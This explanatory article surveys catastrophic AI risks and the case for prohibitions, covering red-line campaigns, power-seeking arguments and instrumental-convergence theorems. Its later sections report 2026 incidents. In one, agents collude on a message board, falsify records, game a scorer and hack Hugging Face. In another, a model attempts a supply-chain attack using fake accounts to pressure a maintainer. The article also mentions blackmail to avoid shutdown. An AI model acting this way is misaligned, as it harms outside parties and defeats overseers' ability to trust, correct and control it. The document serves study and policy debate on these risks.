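# Catastrophic AI risks and the case for prohibiting them: misaligned superintelligence, autonomous weapons and AI-driven control of society

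## What does it mean to prohibit an AI risk, and which risks are meant?

Catastrophic AI risks are possible harms from artificial intelligence that are severe and widespread enough to threaten whole societies. Debate centres on three groups of risks. An AI system far more capable than people might pursue goals that nobody gave it. Armed forces might field weapons that pick their own targets, which could start or widen wars. Governments and companies might use AI to sort, watch and persuade people until discrimination, division or tyranny became hard to undo. Most AI policy tries to manage such dangers through testing, licensing, reporting and liability. Some scientists, campaigners, legislators and diplomats want governments to go further and prohibit a few of the activities that create them, which means banning those activities outright, regardless of any safeguards.

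In the simplest sense, a risk is an unwanted event that may occur. In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024) lists three other senses in use: the cause of such an event, its probability, and its probability multiplied by its severity. A law cannot prohibit a risk itself, only actions that make the event more likely, so every proposal to ban an AI risk has to specify which actions in the chain of causes to prohibit.

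### Four things a rule can forbid

A prohibition can apply to building a capability, using a system in a certain way, the system's own behaviour, or an outcome. The choice determines what evidence is needed to show a breach.

A ban on a capability applies before any harm occurs, and even if nobody ever uses the system. For example, the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, a campaign that began in 2025, would prohibit developing any AI system that can copy or significantly improve itself without explicit human authorisation. To detect a breach, an inspector needs access to the developer's training runs and to tests of unreleased models. Even then, a negative result proves little, because a model may behave differently under test. Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, told delegates in July 2026 that leading models can deceive people and recognise when they are being tested,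 according to the United Nations' *From AI to ‘killer robots’* (2026).

A ban on a use binds whoever deploys the technology but doesn't restrict the technology itself. The usual example is social scoring, in which an authority rates people on their conduct and treats them better or worse accordingly. The software may be ordinary, so an inspector has to use contracts, case files and testimony from the people scored to find out what officials do with the scores. Penalties normally come after the offence.

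A behaviour here means something the AI system does, whether or not a user asked for it. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, and eight colleagues proposed several rules against such behaviours in the World Economic Forum's *AI red lines* (2025), including one that AI systems must not break into computer systems. Evidence of a break-in would be in the developer's or the victim's activity logs. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) recounts how, in July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents broke out of their testing environments and hacked the software platform Hugging Face. The duty to prevent such behaviour has to fall on the company that built or ran the system, because the system itself cannot be fined.

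A rule about outcomes applies regardless of how the system works. Such a rule might prohibit a bank's lending software from leaving one ethnic group worse off without good reason. A single refused loan isn't enough to show a violation, so a regulator has to compare the results for many applicants. That evidence exists only after the harm has happened. This is tolerable for loans, but after human extinction no one would be left to enforce the rule.

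The categories overlap in practice. Russell and his colleagues include inadvertent discrimination among forbidden behaviours, although it is visible only in outcomes. The campaign also lists self-replication as a behaviour, but its wording covers any system capable of it. A company whose model could copy itself and never did would break a rule against the capability but not one against the behaviour. In September 2026, Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, treated behaviour as proof of a capability that no one should have built when he said that a system that escapes its test environment, or blackmails developers to avoid shutdown, is "AI that is too powerful" (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*).

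Prohibitions also differ in how long they last. A permanent ban, such as the European Union's ban on a list of AI practices, has no end date and no exit conditions. A moratorium lasts until a date or until stated conditions hold. The call to prohibit superintelligence is for a moratorium, because its signatories would lift the prohibition given scientific consensus on safety and strong public support. OpenAI has set itself a much smaller moratorium. Under its framework, if a model passes a critical level of skill at cyberattack, the company is to "halt further development" until it has specified adequate safeguards.

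A restriction, by contrast, permits the activity on conditions such as a licence or a human check. A "red line" is an AI use or behaviour held to be unacceptable in all circumstances, but much of what governments and companies call a red line is a restriction. At the Seoul AI summit in 2024, leading companies pledged to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable "unless adequately mitigated", so a company can proceed once it judges its own mitigation adequate.

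### The three groups of risk

Superintelligence means an AI system that greatly exceeds the best humans at essentially all cognitive tasks. Legal texts define it differently, and the definition determines which systems a ban would cover. Misalignment means that an AI system pursues goals or behaves in ways that its developers and users did not intend. A chatbot with limited abilities can be misaligned, but its owner can switch it off. The catastrophic case is a misaligned system whose abilities make switching it off impossible.

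An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects targets and applies force to them without further human intervention. An example is a drone that flies to an area and chooses which vehicle to hit, as opposed to one that a pilot steers by video. UN Secretary-General António Guterres called such weapons "killer robots" and asked for a ban under international law, in a speech that the United Nations published as *Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights* (2026). Unlike misalignment, this danger can arise even when the weapon does exactly what its makers intended.

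The third group, AI-driven control of society, depends less on machines that act alone. Much of it works through decision-support systems, software that ranks, scores or recommends but leaves the formal decision to a person. Such systems score prisoners for parole and propose targets for armies. Their weak point is automation bias, people's tendency to accept a machine's recommendation even when they have reason to doubt it. Guterres said of justice, healthcare and policing that "machines can inform, but humans must decide". But an official who signs whatever the software proposes is the decision-maker in name only, so a law that merely required a human signature would meet Guterres's wording and change very little.

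| Group | Who does the harm | How fast it comes | Can it be reversed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned superintelligence | The AI system, against its developers' intentions | Perhaps abruptly, perhaps after years of smaller failures | Not if humanity dies out or loses control for good |
| Autonomous weapons and escalation | Armed forces and armed groups | Minutes to weeks in a crisis | Wars can end; the dead stay dead, and recovery from nuclear war is doubtful |
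| AI-driven control of society | Governments and companies | Years | Usually at first, less so as courts, press and elections weaken |

The entries on speed are rough judgements. The last column matters most to the case for prohibition. Regulators can learn from a mistake if a court or an election can still correct it. Lock-in removes that possibility, because it is a state of affairs that the people living under it can no longer change.

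### Does discrimination belong on the same list as extinction?

"Catastrophic" has no agreed threshold. Existential risk is a narrower term, which Kasirzadeh uses for outcomes that would cause human extinction or an irreversible decline in humanity's potential to thrive. A war that killed ten million people and then ended would be catastrophic but not existential.

Researchers have usually separated existential risks from "social" or "ethical" ones such as discrimination, misinformation and loss of privacy, because they consider the social harms more local and think societies recover from them. Geoffrey Hinton, the AI pioneer who left Google in 2023 to speak about the dangers of AI, told CNN that year that his worries "are different" from those of Timnit Gebru, a researcher known for work on bias in AI, whose concerns he said were not "existentially serious". The philosopher Toby Ord makes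 the separation part of his definition of an existential catastrophe, which has to be one decisive moment and so excludes a series of lesser disasters, however bad the total.

In what Kasirzadeh calls the decisive hypothesis, AI causes a catastrophe through an abrupt, large-scale event, typically brought about by a superintelligent system. In the accumulative hypothesis, smaller disruptions gradually weaken a society's resilience, until a shock that a healthier society would have absorbed causes an irreversible collapse. This requires the disruptions to reinforce one another. For example, governments step up surveillance, citizens resist, and governments respond with more surveillance, which weakens democratic institutions further. Kasirzadeh compares the process to the way individually minor greenhouse gas emissions add up to a serious problem.

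The paper illustrates the idea with a thought experiment set in 2040, called the "perfect storm MISTER". MISTER stands for manipulation, insecurity threats, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. In this scenario, fabricated video and personalised propaganda make reasoned public debate nearly impossible, networks of hijacked household devices attack power grids, and automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025.

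This is thin evidence. A scenario can show that a path is conceivable but not how likely it is, and Kasirzadeh explicitly sets aside the question of where the critical thresholds lie. Without that information, anyone drafting a prohibition would struggle to decide which of many small harms to forbid. Kasirzadeh also grants that not all social risks have existential implications. Discrimination appears in the paper's catalogue of social risks but has no letter of its own in MISTER. A biased hiring tool is unfair to the applicants it rejects, and a court can order the employer to stop using it. For that harm to lead to the collapse of a civilisation, several more things would have to happen, and any of them might not. Polarisation could arguably lead to collapse in fewer steps, because a divided public finds it harder to agree on correcting other problems.

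Another case for a common list does not depend on extinction. In an open letter of September 2026, which Global Issues' *Countries must increase AI regulation to avoid ‘existential risks’* (2026) reproduces in part, Türk argued that the risks of AI should primarily be judged by their impact on human rights. On this view, a grave violation is reason enough to act. Global Partners Digital's *Drawing the Line* (2026), from an organisation that works on human rights and technology, offers a more usable test. It reserves red lines for harms inherent in a system's purpose, where no safeguard is sufficient, and favours lesser measures where better design or oversight can reduce the harm. The organisation thinks social scoring and predictive policing belong on the list. A hiring tool that its makers can audit and repair would not, and neither, by the same reasoning, would a news feed that divides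 people as a side effect of holding their attention.

A longer list is harder to get states to sign. At the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in July 2026, the EU, Australia and Uruguay referred to AI grounded in international human rights law. The statements of the Group of 77 and China, of Türkiye and of Japan did not mention human rights, according to *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), an analysis on the international law blog EJIL: Talk!. The omission does not prove opposition, but it suggests that states would be less likely to accept a rights-based list than a ban on machines launching nuclear weapons, a practice the United States and China have both already renounced.

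### The Global Call for AI Red Lines

The best-known attempt to get such a list agreed is the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, which began on 22 September 2025, around the opening of the UN General Assembly. It is run by two civil-society groups, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society. More than 300 prominent figures have signed it, including 15 Nobel or Turing laureates and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. They ask governments to reach an international agreement by the end of 2026 on red lines that are "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms".

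The signatories did not commit to any particular prohibition, but the organisers give examples of uses and behaviours that could be prohibited. The uses include delegating nuclear launch decisions to AI, killing without meaningful human control, mass surveillance, and persuading whole populations more effectively than human experts could. The behaviours include self-replication and helping to develop weapons of mass destruction. Another example, the termination principle, would forbid developing any system that people could not shut down immediately if they lost control of it. A treaty would set the rules, national regulators would license and audit developers, and a technical body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency would verify compliance.

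Russell and his colleagues at the World Economic Forum had already suggested three tests for a good red line. The forbidden behaviour should be well defined and measurable, it should be obviously unacceptable, and the rule should hold across countries and contexts. They admitted that some of their own examples fail these tests. Whether advice on weapons of mass destruction is effective depends on what the user already knows and intends. A rule against discrimination fails the third test because legally protected groups vary from country to country.

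Some of the dangers closest to superintelligence are also hard to define. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks* (2025), a companion essay to the campaign, concedes this about "power-seeking", because a system that acquires more computing power may simply be doing its job. Self-replication is easier to define because it consists of identifiable actions. The essay would require developers to show with high confidence, before release, that a system will not cross a red line. It says that they "probably" cannot do this for today's large language models. Taken literally, the requirement would keep present systems off the market, even with a short list of behavioural red lines, until someone invented a design that allowed such proof. The essay accepts this and draws a comparison with nuclear power, where operators must demonstrate very low failure rates before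 they start a reactor. But the requirement is far more demanding than the campaign's description of red lines as the "lowest common denominator" among states suggests, and governments that want AI industries have an obvious reason to refuse it.

No government process is publicly known to have adopted the campaign's list or opened treaty negotiations on it, and the deadline is less than four weeks away. The organisers had hoped that states would endorse initial red lines at the India summit in February 2026 and that the July Dialogue would define a fuller set in its outcome document. They hoped a General Assembly resolution or a joint ministerial statement would then start negotiations. They report contacts with diplomats from over twenty countries and a UNESCO subgroup on the subject, but that subgroup belongs to a network of academics and civil-society organisations, which cannot bind states.

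The phrase "red lines" has spread further than the proposal. Guterres made it one of four priorities at the July Dialogue, but he applied it to dignity, discrimination and human decision-making, not to loss of control over AI. EJIL: Talk! observed that states' statements there offered very little on which forum should keep AI from endangering peace and security. In September the Security Council held its first meeting devoted to the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, and the United States and China reached a deal on AI incidents that the Center on International Cooperation describes as narrow. *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* (Le Monde Informatique, 2026) reports that leaders from more than twenty countries called that month for stronger human oversight of the most advanced systems, and that France did not sign.

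American opposition is the largest obstacle. President Trump rejected any "globalist scheme" for controlling AI in a September speech to the UN General Assembly (Xinhua, *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly*, 2026). At talks in Shenzhen in November, he warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while President Xi called for AI to remain under human control (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). Two days later, separate UN-backed talks on autonomous weapons ended with an agreement to continue for two more years but no firm rules (Associated Press, *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, 2026). The Global Dialogue next meets in New York in May 2027, five months after the campaign's deadline.

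## Why might a superintelligent system pursue goals that nobody chose?

The case for banning superintelligence depends on a claim about machines that do not exist yet: that people could build a system far more capable than themselves and then find it working towards something they never asked for. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, divided the argument into six premises about the period up to 2070. In shortened form they are:

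1. It will become possible and affordable to build AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power (such as research, strategy, engineering and persuasion), that make and carry out plans, and that understand what gaining power over people would do for those plans.
2. Companies and governments will have strong incentives to build and deploy such systems.
3. It will be much harder to build systems that would never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but that look attractive enough to deploy.
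4. Some deployed systems will seek power in unintended ways, with effects on the scale of $1 trillion of damage.
5. Some of this power-seeking will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe.

Each of the six premises is conditional on the earlier ones, so the probability of the conclusion is the product of their probabilities. Assigning 90% to every premise gives a risk of 53%, and assigning 70% gives 12%.

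### Can people build such systems, and would they?

Newport (2026), a computer scientist, rejects the first step of the argument in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*. Newport writes that nobody knows how to create superintelligent machines or whether they are possible, and that scaling up today's language models will not be nearly enough. AI companies expect their models to program better versions of themselves, known as recursive self-improvement, but Newport considers this a science-fiction trope from the 1960s.

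But premise 1 requires less than superintelligence. It requires that by 2070 AI systems beat the best humans at some of the tasks that bring power. In *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, Williams (2026) separates claims about where AI is heading from claims about its speed and scale, and much of Newport's objection concerns speed.

Premise 2 is less controversial. Developers already embed language models in "language agents", which take an objective from a user, make a plan and carry it out. Agents that can complete complex plans alone could replace human workers, which would give them potentially enormous economic value, as Tarsney (2025) points out in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*

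### Two ways to get the wrong goal

Developers train a modern AI system by adjusting billions of internal numbers, called weights, until its behaviour scores well on some measure. They don't write a goal into it directly. Premise 3 is that this process often goes wrong in ways that are hard to spot, which might happen for two main reasons.

In specification gaming, developers reward a system for something other than what they want. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (Thorstad, 2026) describes a system that researchers trained to stack a red Lego brick on a blue one. They rewarded the system according to the height of the red brick's bottom face when it let go. The system flipped the red brick over, which raised that face without any stacking. Another agent, which lost points for every dry tomato plant it could see, put a bucket over its head and stopped watering. Stuart Russell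 imagined the same mistake in a superintelligent system told to cure cancer as fast as possible. It would give every living person tumours because that is the quickest way to run the medical trials.

In goal misgeneralisation, the measure is right but the system learns a different goal that happened to fit the training data. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco et al., 2021) demonstrated this with CoinRun, a simple video game in which the player dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the far right end of the level, so "get the coin" and "get to the end" earned the same reward. When the researchers put the coin elsewhere, the agent still played skilfully but usually missed the coin and went to the end of the level.

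More varied training helps. Shah and colleagues, in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), repeated the experiment with the coin placed at random within the last fifth of the level, and the resulting agent collected coins anywhere. But they already knew that the coin's position was the feature to vary. For a superintelligent system, the situation that matters most is a real opportunity to take control from people, which developers can't safely include in training.

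Thorstad doubts that either kind of error would become catastrophic. The Lego and CoinRun systems were very simple, whereas a language model has absorbed a great deal about what people mean and value. When Thorstad gave OpenAI's GPT-4o the cancer task and asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours, the model refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is good evidence against the idea that a machine would take orders too literally, but weaker evidence about what a system would do, because it could understand what people want without being disposed to do it. A system with a bad goal would also have reason to give the right answers. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) therefore lists as one precondition for catastrophe that some systems can tell whether they are in training or in use.

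### Why most goals favour staying switched on

The orthogonality thesis, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom put forward in 2012, holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal, meaning something an agent pursues for its own sake. Bostrom's stock example is a brilliant machine whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. If the thesis is right, intelligence alone would not prevent a superintelligent system from having a strange goal, though the thesis doesn't predict that it will have one.

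Most strange goals sound harmless, so Premise 4 needs a further idea, called instrumental convergence. Bostrom, building on 2008 work by the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro, argued that some intermediate aims are useful for almost any final goal. Whether a machine's goal is to make paperclips or cure cancer, it will do better if it stays on, keeps its goal unchanged, and acquires money, computing power and information. Russell gives the example of a machine told to fetch coffee, which can't do so if it has been switched off.

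Not every item on that list is well established. Southan, Ward and Semler argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. The argument that agents will tend to avoid shutdown is stronger, and Turner and colleagues formalized it mathematically in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2019).

The smallest version has four outcomes. An AI system can accept shutdown, which leads to outcome S, or stay on and pick any one of outcomes A, B and C. Its goal gives each outcome a value. Since we don't know the goal, we treat the four values as independent draws from one continuous distribution. The best policy is simply to go wherever the highest value is. Ties have probability zero and nothing distinguishes the four outcomes in advance, so each has a 1/4 chance of being the highest. Shutdown is best only when S comes top, and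 therefore:

P(the best policy avoids shutdown) = 1 − 1/4 = 3/4

Counting the possible rankings gives the same answer, since four outcomes can be ranked in 24 ways and S is first in six of them. The probability depends on the number of outcomes but not on the shape of the distribution. If *n* outcomes are available to a system that stays on, the probability that one of them ranks first is *n*/(*n* + 1), which is 99% when *n* is 99.

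The full theorem covers systems that move step by step through a finite set of states and collect a reward in each. It doesn't assume a particular distribution of rewards. Turner and colleagues take any assignment of rewards to states and consider all the ways of shuffling those rewards around. If the futures open to a system that stays on include a relabelled copy of the futures open after shutdown, then at least as many shuffles favour staying on as favour shutdown. They define the power of a state *s* as

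Power(*s*) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[*V*\*(*s*) − *R*(*s*)]

Here *V*\*(*s*) is the most reward the system can collect starting from *s*, *R*(*s*) is the reward for being in *s* already, and E is the average over the goals the system might have. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count, and the fraction in front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. So power here means being well placed to achieve whatever goal the system turns out to have. Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), applies the result to the video game Pac-Man, where the best policy for most reward functions avoids dying immediately, even though most of those functions look nothing like the game's real score.

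Turner and colleagues note that their theorem describes optimal policies, which training rarely produces, and assumes that the system can see the full state of its environment. They conjecture that such policies would also gather resources at other agents' expense, but have not proved it.

### Training does not draw goals at random

The main objection to the theorem is that the figure of 3/4 measures our ignorance of the goal, and developers don't choose goals at random. Thorstad illustrates this with a person who can help an old lady across the street or rob her. Swapping the values the person places on these two actions yields a robber, but it doesn't follow that the person could easily have become one. Adding blackmail and murder to the options multiplies the possible rankings that put a crime first, but it doesn't make the person more dangerous. Similarly, if training led 99 systems out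 of 100 to value shutdown most, the best policy for those 99 would be to accept shutdown, however many other outcomes were available.

Thorstad also shows that the count depends on how the options are described. Suppose developers replace shutdown with "Dreamland", a set of harmless internal states that the system can never leave. If Dreamland has nine states and staying out still offers three outcomes, the arithmetic of the four-outcome case gives a 9/12, or 3/4, chance that the best policy is to enter. If that calculation is right, developers can easily fix the danger by adding Dreamland. But it may be wrong because a sensible agent would regard all nine states as much the same, in which case counting states is not a good guide to behaviour. I find the second answer far more believable, and it removes much of the theorem's predictive force.

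In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow assumes for the sake of argument that a superintelligent system's desires are randomly selected, but does not conclude that catastrophe is the default outcome. An agent with such desires is biased towards choices that leave less to chance and towards keeping its present desires. An early move that opens up later choices belongs to many different plans, so there are more plans that involve gaining power, and one of them is likelier to be the best. But these plans also leave more to chance, which the agent is biased against. Gallow has "no idea" which bias would be stronger in a given decision.

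Tarsney replies to both critics by using randomness to represent our ignorance of a system's goal, without claiming that real goals are random. We can still make some predictions without knowing the goal. If one option offers everything that another does and more, an agent with an unknown goal is more likely to choose it. Staying on is roughly such an option, because a system that stays on can usually get the results of being off by doing nothing.

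But the prediction can fail when a choice involves trade-offs, as most real choices do. Suppose there are again four outcomes and an agent has two options. The first lets it rule out any one outcome and makes the other three equally likely. The second lets it raise one outcome's probability to 1/2, leaving 1/6 for each of the others. An agent that values three outcomes at 1 and the fourth at 0 should choose the first option, which has an expected value of 1 instead of 5/6. An agent that values only one outcome at 1 and the rest at 0 should choose the second, which has an expected value of 1/2 instead of 1/3. We therefore can't tell which option gives an agent more useful power without knowing something about its goal.

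Near-absolute power is the exception, because an agent that had it could achieve almost any goal. Tarsney therefore expects the argument to predict behaviour best where such power is within reach. It would be of little use for predicting the behaviour of AI systems that have many rivals of similar strength, but more useful for a superintelligent system with a good chance of overpowering everyone else.

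Another reply to the objection considers only goals that fit an agent's training. According to *The Veto Variable* (2026), Krakovna and Kramar showed in 2023 that an agent with such a goal is still likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. Goals that fit the training can be bad ones, as in CoinRun, where training had ruled out standing still but not running past the coin. This only partly answers the objection, since real training may favour some of the remaining goals over others. Turner has also come to doubt that trained systems aim at reward at all, which weakens any inference from theorems about reward to the behaviour of actual models.

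### From some power to all of it

Premise 5 assumes much more than it appears to. Thorstad observes that nearly everyone wants money, but few people rob banks and hardly anyone tries to rule the world. Most people have other values that outweigh the gain. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about states, which seek power but don't destroy every competitor, perhaps because they give some weight to the welfare of foreigners. An AI system with even a modest concern for people might stop well short of disempowering them.

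Gaining power also doesn't always mean taking it from someone else. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza, each so deferential that any of them could decide the toppings. Each has complete power over the order without reducing anyone else's. Conflict begins when agents want different things and won't give way. That is the case when operators want to switch off a system that has reason to stay on, but how far the system would go to stop them depends on what else it values.

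Few people who accept the first five premises reject the sixth. Some philosophers do, because they think that people who never come to exist lose nothing, or that our successors might be wiser than we are. Carlsmith assumes only that systems beyond human control shouldn't take power from humans, not that humans should keep it forever.

### The claim that everyone would die

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute go much further than Carlsmith. In their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that building superintelligence with anything like current methods would predictably lead to human extinction. AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) sets out their reasoning.

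Yudkowsky and Soares argue that training selects for behaviour and shapes a system's inner drives only indirectly, so its goals can differ from the intended ones without being random. They compare training to natural selection, which favoured early humans who sought out energy-rich food and did so by giving them a taste for sugar. In their environment, eating sweet food meant getting energy. Modern humans, with far more control over what they eat, invented sucralose, which tastes sweet and provides no energy. Similarly, a system trained to win human approval might find, once it had the means, that drugging people produced more approval than helping them. Or it might have acquired some preference as remote from human welfare as sucralose is from sugar. Such a system could harm people without malice, just as people destroy orangutans' habitat because they want the land, though most of them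 wish orangutans no harm.

Yudkowsky and Soares are sure that a superintelligent system would win a conflict with humanity. AI systems can copy themselves almost instantly, think faster than people and work without rest. The two compare such a conflict to a chess game between a person and the program Stockfish, where anyone can predict that Stockfish will win without being able to predict its moves.

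The sugar analogy is the best part of this argument because it answers the objection that training isn't random. Evolution wasn't random either, and it still produced creatures that pursue things other than what it selected for. But evolution had no plan and couldn't inspect its results. Carlsmith notes that chimpanzees did nothing to steer the evolution of humans, whereas people will control much of the process that produces AI. Developers can test a system, find that it runs past the coin, and train it again. This gives them an advantage, though not a guarantee, and the book's argument holds only if that advantage is almost worthless. Lawfare's review identifies three questions that Yudkowsky and Soares leave open: how hard alignment is, whether a misaligned system would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds the first superhuman one. *If someone builds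 it, will everyone die?*, a partly sympathetic critique in The Argument, likewise concludes that the book proves much less than its title claims.

### AI as a normal technology

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor dispute this whole account in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They claim that people can control AI by the means they have used for other powerful technologies. They still compare AI's importance to that of the Industrial Revolution, and *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) explains that "normal" doesn't mean mundane.

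The essay distinguishes capability from power, which it defines as the ability to change one's environment. Greater capability leads to loss of control only if people let capable systems acquire power. Yudkowsky and Soares think no one could stop such systems from acquiring it, so safety depends on getting their goals right. Narayanan and Kapoor would concentrate on preventing it by giving a system access only to what its task requires, making its actions reversible, monitoring it with simpler and more reliable software, and installing circuit breakers that stop it when it crosses a set limit. They expect these methods to work because they don't think AI will be meaningfully more capable than people using AI.

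Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that a dangerously literal machine would ever be given control of anything important. A robot told to fetch paperclips from the shop as quickly as possible might run red lights or steal the paperclips. Its owners would shut it down and redesign it long before anyone put it in charge of a factory. A deceptive system could pass early tests, but Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an engineering problem in which developers have the advantage of access to the system's internals. They call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that its true probability may be zero and that further research could settle the matter.

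The argument from gradual adoption is persuasive for clumsy systems but less so for those in premise 3, which by definition look good enough to deploy. Trials can also do harm. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were still being tested. In *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, the AI Futures Project, a group of forecasters who expect rapid progress, rejects the essay's claims that control can suffice without alignment, that advanced AI will spread slowly, and that superintelligence is a nearly meaningless idea.

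Narayanan (2026) has since written in *What will be left for us to work on?* that the framework holds unless some discontinuity occurs, such as recursive self-improvement. Narayanan thinks even that would not necessarily produce superintelligence, because progress would still face bottlenecks outside the laboratory. But in a September 2026 note, Narayanan wrote that human control depends on people remaining involved at enough points in AI research, and could break down in a fully closed loop, in which AI builds its own successors. Narayanan considers such a loop a better target for regulation than superintelligence itself. OpenAI said the same month that fully autonomous self-improvement was not yet happening, and that nobody should pursue it until they could do so safely.

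## What do present AI systems show about this danger?

No existing AI system could take power from humanity, so the evidence on misalignment comes from weaker systems, mostly in tests. In July 2026, two such tests affected outsiders. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, and an Anthropic model tried to plant malicious code in a stranger's software project. Investigators have since studied transcripts of both incidents, including the reasoning the models wrote as they worked. That reasoning is the best available evidence of what an agent "believed" or "wanted", but it may be incomplete or misleading.

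### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a benchmark in which each agent must break into a piece of software through a specified flaw and bring back a string of data that proves it got in. The company launched tens of thousands of agents and meant each to work alone. Some tasks were accidentally impossible because the specified flaw could not be exploited. Agents stuck on these tasks found a way to leave messages for one another, according to *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a report from METR, which evaluates AI models. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research wrote it after six days at OpenAI's offices. They found that about 1,200 agents used the message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 of these agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

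Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task. They didn't submit these flags because they expected the scoring system to check how they had obtained them and fail the agents for cheating. OpenAI had never set up that check, so submitting the flags would have worked. The agents instead spent days trying to make their cheating look legitimate by replacing the target programs with easier ones, interfering with the grading and falsifying the records of their own actions. They attacked Hugging Face mainly to look for clues about how the scorer worked.

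When the attack began, 533 agents had been on the board for at least four hours, and more than 90% of them soon took part. METR concluded that they recognised the attack as unethical and outside their task. They joined because they thought the board's research would be useful and were generally inclined to help their peers.

Some of this matches the theory of instrumental convergence. The agents' only goal was to pass a test, yet they gathered passwords, computing resources and allies to achieve it. The theory's prediction of self-preservation fits less well, because some agents volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their own chance of passing, so that others could learn from the result. Agents acting as recruiters looked for volunteers with little budget left and sometimes put considerable pressure on them.

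At least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts contained falsified records of what an agent had done. The cases METR noticed were all small, obvious trials of the technique, but it may have missed subtler ones. Greenblatt (2026), in a summary of the same investigation, adds that the agents rarely seemed motivated to deceive people and were instead trying to fool the automated scorer.

The investigation had serious gaps. It excluded the unsanctioned message boards that agents had used in training since May, and the agents' later intrusions into OpenAI's own systems. METR could not query the main model involved, which OpenAI describes as a research prototype that it did not intend to release. The investigators had to delegate much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report. METR stands by its conclusions but admits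 that it made some decisions about the text partly to keep companies willing to invite outsiders. The agreed questions also did not cover whether these agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, which is what matters most for predicting how stronger systems will behave.

### Claude Mythos 5 and the replays

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests new models for dangerous abilities. In July 2026, it asked Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve a flag from a simulated computer network. AISI deliberately gave the model internet access and turned off the filters that normally block cyberattacks. AISI's *Incident Report* says that on 28 July its security team noticed unusual data transfers out of its research systems. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs, Mythos 5 had taken actions beyond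 the exercise that affected real people and organisations.

In the worst run, the model attempted a supply-chain attack, which means planting malicious code in software that other people will install. It submitted the code to a project unrelated to the test, created fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it, and tried to trick other AI coding assistants. AISI (2026) reports that the attempt caused no real-world harm.

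Mythos 5 had described the maintainer as a "persona", a character invented for the exercise. If it had good reason to think so, the incident would be closer to an honest mistake than to a sign of bad goals. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) checked this for AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* by replaying the run in a simulation with no internet connection. They stopped the transcript just before the model submitted its code, then edited the summary of earlier work that the model uses to resume a long task. Up to 16 edits suggested or stated that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the test. They then let the model continue and, separately, asked it whether the attack would hurt anyone.

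After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. But even with all 16 edits in place, it continued the attack in all 25 replays. When the researchers added a section that said DO NOT ATTACK, it still attacked in 3 out of 25.

An honest mistake is therefore unlikely. The researchers think that Mythos 5 engaged in "motivated reasoning", reaching whatever conclusion let it continue the task. They found 15 kinds of invalid argument in the models' answers, all supporting the claim that the maintainer was simulated. For example, in 12% of its answers Mythos 5 treated the date, 2026, as a sign that its surroundings were artificial, although it really was 2026. The researchers suspect that training rewarded such reasoning because it helped models finish tasks, but they could not confirm this without access to the training data.

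The replays also weaken the reassurance that Thorstad took from GPT-4o's sensible answer to the cancer task, because Mythos 5 gave sensible answers too and still attacked. Five other models from Anthropic and OpenAI often did the same when the researchers asked whether the attack would harm a real person. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, answers and behaviour clearly differed in just two of the five, so the size of the mismatch depends partly on the wording of the question.

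### Do newer models behave better?

Järviniemi and colleagues tested whether the incident was a fluke by putting eight models through 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges, each with an opportunity to attack an uninvolved third party.

| Model | Developer | Runs in which it tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason it gave when it did not complete an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% | Practical obstacles |
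| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% | Practical obstacles |
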